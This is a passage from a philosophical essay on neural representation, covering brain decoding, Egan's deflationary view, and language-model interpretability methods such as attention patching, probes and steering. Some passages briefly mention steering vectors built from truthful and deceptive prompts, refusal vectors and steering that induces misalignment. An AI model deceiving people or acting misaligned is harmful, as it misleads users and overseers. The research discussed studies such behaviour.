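The third proposal starts from maps. Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, sets out a widely accepted version by Paweł Gładziejewski, which has four conditions:

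1. The parts of the vehicle match the parts of the target one to one, and a relation among the first mirrors a relation among the second. If one dot is to the left of another on a map, the first town is west of the second.
2. This similarity guides action, so a traveller with a more accurate map is more likely to arrive.
3. The vehicle can guide action even when the target is absent.
4. The system can detect errors, for example when the map keeps leading the traveller astray.

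A single face cell fails the first condition, since many faces produce the same firing rate. A population of cells does better. If A is the table of all the cells' sensitivities, a face f produces the pattern Af, and for any two faces

Af − Ag = A(f − g).

Equal differences between faces therefore produce equal differences between patterns. If the cells' sensitivities vary enough, faces with different descriptions always produce different patterns.

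Facchin nevertheless concludes that nobody has observed a structural representation in the brain, in single neurons, in maps on the cortex, or in patterns across many cells. He is right that similarity isn't enough, and Chang and Tsao's recordings don't show that monkeys use the similarity or can detect errors in it. But his conclusion seems too strong about the first condition, similarity itself, because Chang and Tsao's rule could meet it, at least for the faces they tested.

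It is also hard to explain what a state is about in terms of resemblance. Fifty numbers could describe either faces or cars, so the same patterns that resemble a set of faces would also resemble a suitable set of cars. Facchin accepts that something else, such as function, may make a state about its target, while resemblance determines only how the state represents it.

On the resemblance proposal, an arbitrary index, such as the address 101 or apparently a chickadee's barcode, has no content. This proposal therefore comes closest of the four to the distinction between containing an object and selecting it.

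### Use by a downstream system

In the last proposal, whether a state is a representation depends on what the rest of the brain does with it. Heemskerk imagines a neuron that fires 50 times a second to green and 100 times a second to blue. The neurons that receive its signals respond to any rate above 50 as they would to 50. An experimenter with an electrode can tell green from blue, but the rest of the brain can't, so Heemskerk denies that the neuron represents the difference between the two colors.

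The face cell would then represent whatever later stages can extract from its firing and use. If they use the firing to find another animal's eyes, the cell's response to the socket is a mistake. If they use it only to recognise a certain shape, the response may be correct, since the socket may have that shape. The proposal makes the question of content partly empirical, but the experimenter has to know what the later stages do to answer it.

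On this view, an index has two contents, depending on which user one considers. In the eight-picture machine, the part that fetches the picture uses 101 only as a location, while someone looking at the screen uses the whole chain to find out about, say, a dog. If an engineer replaces the dog picture with a cat picture, 101 keeps the same content for the fetching part but now leads the viewer to a cat. Similarly, the cortex may need a hippocampal index only to determine which cells to reactivate, while the animal uses the result to find a seed.

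### How decoding works

Experimenters usually learn about neural representations by decoding, and a common method requires no theory of content. Suppose that researchers want to know whether activity in some region differs between faces and houses. They show a volunteer many photographs of each in a scanner and divide the region into n small blocks called voxels. Each photograph then gives n measurements, x₁ to xₙ. A linear classifier adds them up with weights,

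s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

and answers "face" if s is positive and "house" if it is negative. The researchers adjust the weights w and the constant b on part of the data until the answers are as accurate as possible. They then test the classifier on data that it has not yet processed, repeat this with different parts of the data held back, and average the scores. If the average is reliably above 50%, the activity contains information about whether the photograph showed a face.

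Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue that researchers often go a step further. They treat successful decoding as strong evidence that the activity represents what they decoded, an inference that Ritchie and his co-authors call the decoder's dictum. The reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. If a classifier succeeds, the activity contains information about the stimulus.
2. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, the information must be decodable.
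3. A representation is a state that carries information in a form the brain can use.
4. A neuron that receives signals from many others adds them up with weights, much as a linear classifier does.
5. Information that a linear classifier can extract is therefore in a form the brain can use, so the activity probably represents it.

Ritchie and colleagues reject the conclusion because a classifier can use any difference between the patterns, including differences that the brain does not use. The classifier can be given whichever weights work best, while a neuron has only the weights that its synapses give it. In addition, the scanner measures blood oxygen near neurons, not the signals that neurons pass to one another.

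They support this with cases in which scientists know a lot about the region. Classifiers can identify the tilt of a set of stripes from the primary visual cortex. The columns of cells that respond to particular tilts are too narrow for the scanner to resolve easily, and researchers still disagree about what information the classifiers use. Motion is an even clearer case. In one experiment, classifiers identified motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from V5, even though most cells in V5 respond to the direction of motion and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex do.

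Failure to decode something from a brain region is also not reliable evidence that the region doesn't represent it. Julien Dubois and colleagues scanned monkeys in 2015 and could not use scans of the front part of the face-processing system to decode which face the animals saw, although single cells there distinguish faces well.

*Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* similarly warns that a powerful decoder might classify photographs from activity in the retina, because all visual information passes through it, but this wouldn't make classification the retina's function. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation in which the binary form of numbers was successfully decoded from features of their decimal form, because each binary number matches one decimal number. A decoder can therefore work well even when it uses a different format from the brain's.

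### From decoding to behaviour

*Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* distinguishes information available to the experimenter from information the cortex itself receives. One way to test for the second is to compare trials on which people succeed with trials on which they fail. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher did this in 2007 with volunteers in a scanner who had to tell shapes apart. Ritchie and colleagues report that the category of the shape was decodable both from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, a later region that responds to objects. Decoding from the early areas worked whether or not the volunteer answered correctly, but decoding from the lateral occipital cortex worked only on correct trials.

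The result suggests that the volunteers' answers depended on the information in the later region. *Intrinsic neuronal dynamics predict distinct functional roles during working memory* describes a similar effect in recordings from monkeys that had to remember several items and report which one changed colour. The item that was about to change was harder to decode from their prefrontal cortex on trials when they chose the wrong place.

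A lapse of attention could weaken a region's activity and also cause a wrong answer, even if the region didn't influence the answer. Ritchie and colleagues add that a region may carry information that later areas must convert before the person can act on it. For example, activity in the primary visual cortex can predict whether a person experiences an illusion, but they doubt that this region represents anything beyond simple features such as brightness and tilt.

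They prefer experiments in which the arrangement of the patterns predicts behaviour in detail. In two studies, Thomas Carlson, Ritchie and others measured each pattern's distance from the classifier's dividing line, a distance proportional to the size of s. People categorised an object faster when its pattern was further from the line. A standard theory of decisions predicts this result if the brain uses a similar division. The result is better evidence than a high score, but it is still a correlation.

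Stimulation is a more direct test. Arash Afraz and colleagues trained monkeys to judge whether noisy pictures showed faces, and reported in 2006 that stimulating groups of face cells with a current made the monkeys more likely to choose "face". Later stages of processing evidently use the activity of these cells. The experiment doesn't show whether they use it as a sign of a face or of a face-like shape, because either would lead to the same choice.

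### Egan's deflationary view

Egan argues in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that scientists can explain how a brain does something without deciding what its states represent. Her example is David Marr's theory of how the visual system finds edges. One mechanism takes in the brightness at each point of an image, smooths out the noise, and outputs the rate at which brightness changes. A complete theory describes this mathematical function, the steps and brain structures that carry it out, and the correlations between internal states and the surroundings. These correlations explain why the function is useful. For example, sharp changes in brightness usually occur at the edges of objects, so computing them helps the visual system find those edges.

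For Egan, saying that a state "represents an edge" is a gloss, an informal description that connects the theory with what people wanted to understand. States are accurate or mistaken only relative to a gloss, and the choice of gloss depends partly on the scientist's purposes. A biologist studying the frog's place in its environment may say that a state in the frog's brain means "fly". One studying its survival may say "food", and one studying the mechanism may say "small dark moving thing".

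Orlandi answers that difficulty in deciding among these contents doesn't show that the state has none. Some contents are clearly wrong, because how the animal works and where it lives rule them out. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks any gloss is acceptable, but Egan already accepts the facts about the animal and its environment and denies only that they select a single content.

Heemskerk replies with the example of Chang and Tsao's cells, some of which respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Both kinds compute the same function, because they multiply features by sensitivities and add up the results. Chang and Tsao distinguish them by which features they respond to, and Heemskerk counts these features as content. He also argues that a change of content would change how the system works. Suppose all faces became flat, like mannequins' faces, and each made its own sound,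 and the shape cells came to detect these sounds. Either the monkeys could no longer recognise faces, or their brains would have to do it in a different way.

The two kinds of cell show that the bare function leaves something out. But Egan can say that the missing part is a correlation with shape or appearance, which already belongs in her theory. The imaginary case doesn't separate content from correlation either, because it changes both at once. Heemskerk could answer that most correlations explain nothing, and that only those the brain can decode count as content. As he says, it is still a hypothesis that later areas decode shape in the way Chang and Tsao suppose.

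His defence also requires him to concede that "face" is only a gloss for these cells, whose real content is a precise set of shape values. If the socket has those values, the cell represents it correctly, so the familiar case of the monkey's brain mistaking a socket for a face involves no mistake at the level of the cell. Egan would agree, and their remaining disagreement is mostly over whether to call a correlation that the brain uses "content".

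### Whether the function comes first

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object to the order in which Egan builds her theory. They argue that scientists can't identify a vehicle without assigning it content. Scientists look for activity that varies with a stimulus, suppose that it represents the stimulus, and revise both ideas as evidence comes in. Content would then be part of the science. Egan, in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that the stimulus helps to determine content but isn't itself the content, and that a provisional label may help scientists find a mechanism without being part of the final explanation. Her answer is convincing, because how scientists discover a thing needn't determine what it is.

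Shagrir raises a harder problem in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*. Suppose an electronic gate outputs a high voltage if at least one of its two inputs is high, and a low voltage otherwise. If high voltage means "true", the gate computes OR. If low voltage means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the same gate computes AND. Engineers could connect such gates to two robot arms in different ways, so that OR explains the movement of one arm and AND explains the movement of the other.

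Shagrir suggests that the difference lies in what the voltages represent, for example pressure on the arm or the absence of pressure. If so, content determines the function, and Egan can't treat the function as real and content as a gloss. But the two arms also differ physically in how engineers have connected the gates to sensors and motors, and Egan could use that difference to choose between OR and AND. She would then have to explain why the same kinds of physical facts can settle the function but not the content.

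### Several contents in one population

Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, argue that no natural fact could give neural states a single content. Suppose that two neurons respond to two features of a face, its width X and the darkness of its skin Y, according to

n₁ = ½X + ½Y and n₂ = ½X − ½Y.

Neither neuron alone reveals either feature. But n₁ + n₂ is X, and n₁ − n₂ is Y, so the pair carries both.

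They find a real case in a 2013 experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues. Two monkeys watched moving red and green dots and had to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour, depending on a cue. Most of the cells that the researchers recorded in the prefrontal cortex responded to a mixture of features. Across the whole population, however, motion and colour corresponded to roughly perpendicular directions in the space of possible patterns. Hacohen and Vishne conclude that one state represented both, and continue:

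1. To represent motion is to represent only motion, because a state that represents motion is mistaken if it responds to anything else.
2. The same state can therefore represent motion and colour only relative to two different things, such as two directions in the space of patterns or two biological functions.
3. Nature supplies both of these things together and doesn't pick out one while ignoring the other.
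4. Only a researcher's interest can do that, so the contents depend partly on the researcher.

The assumption that one vehicle carries both contents is doubtful. On a chart of people's heights and weights, a dot's horizontal position shows a man's height and its vertical position shows his weight. These positions are different properties of the same dot, and each has one content. Similarly, n₁ + n₂ and n₁ − n₂ are different quantities. Hacohen and Vishne rightly say that both belong to the pair of neurons rather than to either neuron, but this doesn't make them the same vehicle.

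Their third step also fails. A passenger sitting in a moving train has a speed of zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. He has only one speed relative to each, and both are facts even if nobody is interested in them. Similarly, if one group of neurons adds n₁ and n₂ to control a movement and another subtracts them, the pair could represent X for the first group and Y for the second even if no researcher interpreted it.

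Their examples do show that finding a direction with a decoder establishes little. Any weighted sum of n₁ and n₂ corresponds to some mixture of width and darkness, and there are infinitely many such sums. A theory based on use would count as representations only the sums that later stages extract. Mante's experiment provides some evidence that later stages extracted both features, because colour still slightly affected the monkeys' choices when they were cued to judge motion, and motion affected their choices when they were cued to judge colour.

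This reasoning also applies to the chickadees, in which the same hippocampal cells take part in both the barcodes and the place code. Some directions in the space of their activity might serve as addresses for particular seeds, while others resemble the layout of the hiding places. The cells would then contain or select their objects depending on which aspect of their activity the rest of the brain uses.

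## Stored content and routing in artificial neural networks

Researchers can read and alter every number in an artificial neural network, so they can carry out the removal and substitution tests that are difficult in brains. For example, they can easily make the equivalent of overwriting one of a chickadee's memories while keeping that memory's barcode fixed, which nobody can yet do in the bird.

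Language models, the networks behind chatbots, process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute a probability for each possible next token. Each token starts as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an activation, and a series of layers changes it step by step. The network's weights determine how each layer changes the activations, and after training the weights stay the same for every text. When a network completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", the word must come from the weights, because it isn't in the text. When a network answers a question about a story, the answer may come from earlier in the text instead. Either way, the answer must reach the last token's activation, because the network computes the next word from it. Researchers can find out at which layer the answer arrives and what the activation carried before then.

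### How attention selects and copies

Attention is the step that moves information from one token to another. A network has many attention units, called heads, and each head uses its own weights to turn a token's activation into three shorter lists, the query, the key and the value. The head compares the current token's query q with the key k of each token up to that point. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value v the head adds to the current token's activation:

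aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ) / (exp(q·k₁) + exp(q·k₂) + …)

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

The a's are the attention weights, which always add up to 1. Unlike the network's fixed weights, they change with every text.

Suppose the query is (2, 0) and two earlier tokens have keys (2, 0) and (0, 2). The scores are 2×2 + 0×0 = 4 and 2×0 + 0×2 = 0. (Real networks scale the scores down first, but the principle is the same.) The attention weights are then e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or about 0.98, and about 0.02. If the values are (10, 0) and (0, 10), the output is about (9.8, 0.2), almost a copy of the first value. Changing the first value to (−10, 0) changes the output to about (−9.8, 0.2) but leaves the attention weights the same, because they depend only on the query and the keys. This small version of the substitution test shows that the attention pattern selects a token, while the value carries what the head copies from it.

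Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, separated stored content from routing in the language model Gemma. In one text, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then swaps the contents of R and S and asks what is in R, so the right answer is the sock. The researchers took the attention pattern of a small group of heads from a run on a different text and put it into this run, without changing the values. This transferred a choice of position and almost nothing about the object there. When the pattern came from a text whose answer was the object in the first position, the score for "rabbit", the first object in the original text, rose by 6.79. When the other text had the same layout but different objects, the score for that text's answer rose by only 0.26. If all other scores stay the same, a rise of x multiplies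 a word's odds by eˣ, which gives factors of about 890 and 1.3.

Oh and Demberg also found that when the boxes swap contents, information about the sock comes straight from its first mention in the text, while information about the boxes comes through the sentence about the swap. The network seems to leave the original record unchanged and change the address when a question arrives, rather than updating its record of all three boxes as soon as it processes the swap. They found a similar circuit in Llama models, although there the keys carried most of the information that tied objects to boxes.

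### Pointers to earlier text

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave a model short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one of them believes a container holds. They propose that the network makes two copies of a marker for the order in which things appear. One copy, the address, stays beside the drink, which they call the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the last token. Attention then matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload to the last token.

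The researchers tested this with activation patching, running a network on two texts and copying an activation from one run into the other. In the first story, the right answer was the second drink, coffee, and the first drink was beer. In the other story, the right answer was the first drink, tea. They copied the last token's activation from the tea story into the coffee story, one layer at a time. Between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", which was wrong for both stories but is what a pointer to the first drink should select in the coffee story. After layer 56, the answer was "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activation carried the drink itself.

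Whether an internal state counts as content depends on the step. According to Prakash and colleagues, the network first uses the character and the container to fetch the marker of the right drink, then uses the marker to fetch the drink. The marker is therefore the payload of the first lookback and the pointer for the second. In stories where one character can see the other, they found a further lookback and showed that its two copies depend on each other. At layers 24 to 31, replacing the activations of only the sentence about who sees whom, or of only the later tokens, had no effect, but replacing both changed the answer.

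An address need not be a position in a list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to twenty statements such as "Ann loves ale", and found that position worked well as an address only near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of a small Gemma model's behaviour. The network also used the word in the question, so that "Ann" led to whatever went with Ann. A third kind of pointer picked out the answer word itself, wherever it stood. A formula combining all three predicted the network's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every item the same probability.

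A pointer to the answer word is hard to distinguish from the word itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated the two by testing whether an activation could still produce the word when the text didn't contain it. In one text Ann loves cod, and in the other she loves ale and cod is never mentioned. They copied the last token's activation from the cod text into the model's run on the ale text. At the layer just before retrieval, this did not change the model's answer to "cod", although the same procedure had worked when the second text contained the word. One layer later, the answer was "cod". The earlier activation therefore carried a pointer, which failed without its target, while the later one carried the word.

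A decoder might well fail to distinguish a pointer to a word from the word itself. A pointer to "cod" must differ from a pointer to "ale", so a decoder trained on those differences could presumably predict the network's answer from the earlier activation too. The prediction would be correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the earlier activation already contained the word.

The same division appears in networks that process pictures. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-VL strips of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as which letter was inside the star. They ran the model on two strips with different questions and copied the last token's activation from the first run into the second. When they copied it at layers 23 to 29, the model gave the second strip's letter from the panel selected in the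 first run. From layer 30, it gave the first run's letter in at least 95% of cases.

They also tested the components of the selection separately, at the point where the network processes the word "star". Replacing only the queries of a few heads changed which shape the network looked up in 81.0% of cases. Replacing only the keys led the network, in 83.1% of cases, to look up the right shape as if the panels were arranged as in the other strip. Replacing both transferred the choice of panel in 95.0%. The query therefore carries a description of what to find, and the keys carry the layout. But when the heads read the values of the other picture, the answer stayed the same in 95.4% of cases. These values carried the panel's location, which was the same in both pictures, and other heads fetched the letter later. So although the value carried the final content in the worked example, a head sometimes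 copies only the content's location.

When the network is asked for the letters in all the hearts in a picture, it has to keep track of its progress. Gandikota and colleagues found a state after each comma that marks how far through the picture the list has got. When they copied this state into a run that had not yet written any letters, the network skipped the panel that the other run had already covered, in 91% of pairs at layer 20. The state is neither a list of the letters written so far nor a count of them.

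These experiments use short, artificial texts and pictures, and Prakash and colleagues included only stories that the model got right. The experiments show that networks can use addresses, and that some of the best-studied networks do. It is less clear how much ordinary text generation works this way, though Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same three mechanisms when they put long stretches of filler between the statements.

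### Facts in the weights

The text cannot supply "Paris" if it mentions only the Eiffel Tower. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues suggested that such facts come from the other main part of each layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Leaving out some constants, an MLP changes an activation x by adding

g(k₁·x)v₁ + g(k₂·x)v₂ + …

where g gives little or nothing unless its input is large. The formula resembles attention, but here the keys and values are fixed weights instead of products of the text. If one key matches the activation for "Eiffel Tower" and its value makes "Paris" more likely, the activation works as an address and the weights hold the fact.

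In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to look for where a network stores a fact. They added noise to the activations of the subject's name so that the network lost the answer, then restored the original activations one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring activations in the middle layers did, and they concluded that the MLPs there were the main store. They could also change the network's answer by editing the weights of one of these MLPs.

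The two results seemed to support each other until 2023, when *Does Localization Inform Editing?* showed that edits also succeeded in layers where tracing had not located the fact, and that tracing did not help in choosing the best MLP to edit. This can happen because tracing finds activations that information passes through, and an editor can change the information before, at or after that point. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer other than the one where the fact is stored.

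Later work has not overturned this conclusion. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how the sentence about the Eiffel Tower was worded. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. In one, the layers that tracing picked out were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98, but in the other the correlation was 0.33. Two other methods of locating facts agreed with tracing in both models, so the mismatch wasn't just an error in tracing, and the layers where recall happens may not be the best ones to edit.

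*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes MLPs whose weights researchers calculated to hold a chosen list of pairs. A network around such an MLP could learn to use it for recall, given some changes to its design. The researchers also checked that the network was using the MLP and had not memorised the pairs in its attention weights. This shows that an MLP can act as a store, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) counts the earlier editing work as strong evidence that MLPs in large language models do so.

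But the roles can also be reversed. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained small single-layer networks on random facts about invented subjects. The networks stored the facts in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that initially represent tokens. Each subject's embedding was roughly a sum of all the answers about that subject, and the MLP selected the one that answered the question. To test this, the researchers froze the MLP and gave the subjects new embeddings suited to a new set of facts. The network recalled the new facts without further training of the MLP, so the MLP had learned a way to select answers rather than storing them.

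An embedding that only identifies a subject needs fewer bits than one that holds facts about it. If there are a million subjects and ten questions about each, with a million possible answers per question, an arbitrary address for a subject needs log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. An embedding that holds all ten answers needs about 200. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that embeddings of this second kind can be quite short, since their length need grow only with the number of questions times the logarithm of the number of subjects. They have to be much longer when questions form chains, as in "Who is the mother of the wife of x?". With ten relations and chains of three, an embedding would have to hold 1,000 answers. Otherwise the network must store the facts in its other weights, or output each intermediate answer and use it to look up the next.

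A network that stores facts in its embeddings still stores them in its weights, since embeddings are weights too. But in this network, the activation for a name carries the facts from the start, whereas in the network that Geva and colleagues described, it only selects them. Both networks would give the same answers. Ravfogel and colleagues have only preliminary results for large language models, which may well use both methods.

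### Probes

Researchers most often read an activation by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activation, such as whether a word is a noun. As with brain decoding, a probe may detect a property that later stages don't use, or miss one that is present.

A probe may learn the task itself. Suppose an activation carries two numbers from the text and a probe learns to output their product. If the probe is powerful enough to multiply, its success does not show that the network has multiplied the numbers. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes the general point that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property that follows from the input.

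John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in 2019. They gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict these labels too. As *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) explains, such a probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. The measure they derived from this control task, in the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

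If a large probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and it may have memorised most of the words. A simpler probe that scores 94% and 70% gives better evidence, despite its lower accuracy.

Selectivity can even help identify an arbitrary address. If the eight-picture machine lights a different one of its eight lamps for each picture, a probe can attach any labels to the lamps. It therefore learns random labels as easily as which pictures show a dog, and its selectivity is zero. If the state copied some of the pictures' structure, the real labels should be easier to learn than random ones. However, they would also be easier to learn if the state were an address built from meaningful parts.

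Researchers now design controls around the specific shortcut they suspect a probe could use. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a comparison classifier on short sequences of letters from the text to measure how much one could predict without the network. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a written chain of reasoning would restore a correct answer when researchers patched them in. Early activations worked more often than late ones, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes did better than these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is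 perfect.

### What patching and steering add

Patching goes further than probing because it shows what the rest of the network does with a state. But it can distinguish an address from its content only if the texts are suitable. If Prakash and colleagues had used a single story and changed only the question, a copied pointer and a copied answer would have produced the same drink. Their experiment could distinguish the two because the stories had different drinks in different places, so the state copied from one story was used with the contents of the other.

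Steering is less informative about containment. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes the usual recipe. Researchers run a network on contrasting prompts, for example truthful and deceptive ones, and subtract the average activation for one set from the average for the other. They then add the difference to the activations during a new run:

v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋), h′ = h + cv

where c sets the strength. If the output becomes more truthful, v has an effect on truthfulness. But the effect may come from content in the weights that v merely triggers, much as light on a mouse's tagged cells may have triggered a fear stored elsewhere.

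The same vector v goes into every run, while the replies differ with the prompt, so their details can't come from v. It might still carry a general topic. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) examined vectors that make a model refuse requests and found that the part passing directly through the values of attention heads corresponded to words about refusal and harm. That is some content, but far less than a reasoned refusal contains. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a finding by Tan and colleagues that a vector may work on some inputs and fail, or have the opposite effect, on others. A researcher who names a vector "truthfulness" after a few successes may therefore be describing only one of its effects.

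### Harding's conditions

Philosophers have asked what an activation needs, beyond being decodable, to represent something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions. The activations must carry information about a property of the input, the network must use this information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. She imagines a network that misclassifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the network represents "waltzes" as a verb, which makes sense only if activations can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

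Harding uses probes to test for information. A probe's average loss, measured in bits, is at least the uncertainty about the property that remains once the activation is known. If nouns are equally often singular and plural, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, so if a probe's loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about grammatical number. Harding adds that a single activation is informative only relative to a way of decoding the whole set, just as 101 identifies a picture only for someone with the list of codes.

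To test for use, a researcher changes the activation so that probes become less certain about the property, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the network does worse. Harding's example is "The man with the children ___ at us", where a network should assign "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Without the information about number, it should assign them about the same probability. The first step is difficult because nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the information. Harding uses all the plausible probes as stand-ins for those layers, but she leaves open which probes are plausible. Keeping everything else the same is also difficult, because one activation carries information about many properties, and removing one can damage others.

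Whether a pointer meets the conditions for representing the content it points to depends on the set of inputs. Suppose that Gandikota and colleagues had always put the letter T in the third panel and other letters in the rest. A pointer to the third panel would then carry information about the letter, removing the pointer would spoil the answer, and a wrong pointer would produce a wrong letter. The pointer would therefore represent T by all three conditions. If the letters vary independently of the panels, the pointer carries no information about the letter and represents only the panel. The conditions can therefore distinguish an address from its content only on a task that varies what is stored at each address.

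*Representation in large language models* (2025) criticises Harding for making representation relative to a task, because claims about one task then explain little about others. This is a fair objection to a general theory, but task-relativity helps in telling containment from selection because it requires researchers to say which inputs their claims cover. The paper also rejects the misrepresentation condition as Harding motivates it, arguing that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success at a particular task, much as an old map with half the streets wrong may be good enough for finding the station.

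### Reading a network's beliefs

The characters' beliefs in the stories about drinks are not beliefs of the network. Whether a network has any of its own, and whether a probe could read them, is the subject of Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and that helps to determine the output. They set four conditions, each of which a tag can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

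1. Accuracy: on subjects where the network should have true beliefs, the tag is mostly right.
2. Coherence: the tags fit together logically and do not depend on wording, so a sentence and its negation get opposite tags.
3. Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across different subjects.
4. Use: the network relies on the tag in the way that beliefs should guide an output.

A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that it has found a representation of truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true from false sentences well, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not reliably in the negated ones. Coherence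 alone isn't enough either, since "most Westerners believe this" is about as coherent as "this is true". On uniformity, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that truth could correspond to different directions among the activations even for plain and negated sentences about cities.

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate a test of use with an imagined network that recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. A researcher shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the network then recommends a newspaper instead, it was relying on the tag. Use of such a tag is harder to test in general than use of grammatical number, because the effect of a belief depends on what else the network is doing. For example, true beliefs would help it deceive as well as inform.

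Even a tag that met all four conditions would contain less than a belief. The researcher supplies the sentence, and the tag adds only a verdict, which is at most 1 bit if the options are true and false. The other information the network uses is in its weights and the text. People still believe that Paris is in France while they are asleep, and the nearest equivalent in an idle network is a disposition in its weights. So a truth probe may detect a judgement as the network makes it, but it cannot list what the network believes.

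In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used a probe that gave each sentence probabilities of being true, false or neither for the network. They applied a similar probe to conditionals of the form "Given x, P" to measure the stability of a belief P, which is the proportion of other claims x, among those the network does not reject, that leave P above the threshold for belief. A network might support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France" but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which would make its belief about Oslo less stable.

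In 12 models and three subject areas, the probabilities came close to coherence. The typical adjustment needed to make them consistent was between 0.015 and 0.062. Dies and colleagues then compared beliefs of equal strength and challenged the models about them in conversation. The less stable beliefs shifted more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%). This is better evidence than accuracy because it connects the readings with later behaviour. But it is a correlation, and some claims may simply be easier to dispute. Dies and colleagues also found that different models tended to have the same unusually fragile beliefs, and they point out that features of the sentences could explain this.

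A truth probe may also track a property closely related to truth instead of truth itself. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested models on falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed. Its truth probe worked well on other sets of factual statements but, according to the paper, may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. A second probe, with a direction almost perpendicular to the truth probe's, could distinguish falsehoods believed in that era from other falsehoods. The activations therefore carry at least two properties that a researcher might call belief.

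Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, avoid the problem by not looking inside. They asked models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, one of which was whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. Their statistical model assigns each case a single number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, and for yes-or-no decisions it assumes that

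logit P(yes) = a + b·logit(z)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and a and b depend on the question. For the most capable models, a z inferred from some answers predicted the others well. It put pairs of outcomes in the right order 80–95% of the time.

This is good evidence that such models behave as if they had beliefs about these cases. It doesn't show that any activation carries z from one question to the next, because the network could have recomputed its estimate each time from the same weights and the same description of the patient. Smolin and Wilder also found that the inferred beliefs changed while a model reasoned in writing. Part of the store is therefore the model's written reasoning, which a researcher can delete or replace without changing the weights.

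## Translating activations into text

A probe can detect only the property that a researcher trained it to detect. An activation verbalizer is a language model that receives an activation from another language model, the target, and describes it in ordinary sentences, so its output can include things that nobody thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes the method as turning a model's thoughts into text. It says that activations in Anthropic's Claude models "encode Claude's thoughts", which is a containment claim. But a verbalizer has extensive knowledge of its own, so it could produce a true and detailed description from an activation that only selects a topic.

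### The natural language autoencoder

To use a verbalizer, researchers write a prompt for it and overwrite the numbers at one position in the prompt with the target's activation. The verbalizer then continues the prompt. In the simplest methods, such as Patchscopes, the verbalizer is usually an unmodified copy of the target, and the prompt might be "The name of the city is". Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) instead trains the copy to answer questions about activations, and gives it the activations of every token in the text. The training needs questions whose answers researchers already know.

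Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement by training two models together. A verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and a reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Both start as copies of the target. Each round of training works like this:

1. The researchers run the target on some text and record one token's activation h, scaled to length 1.
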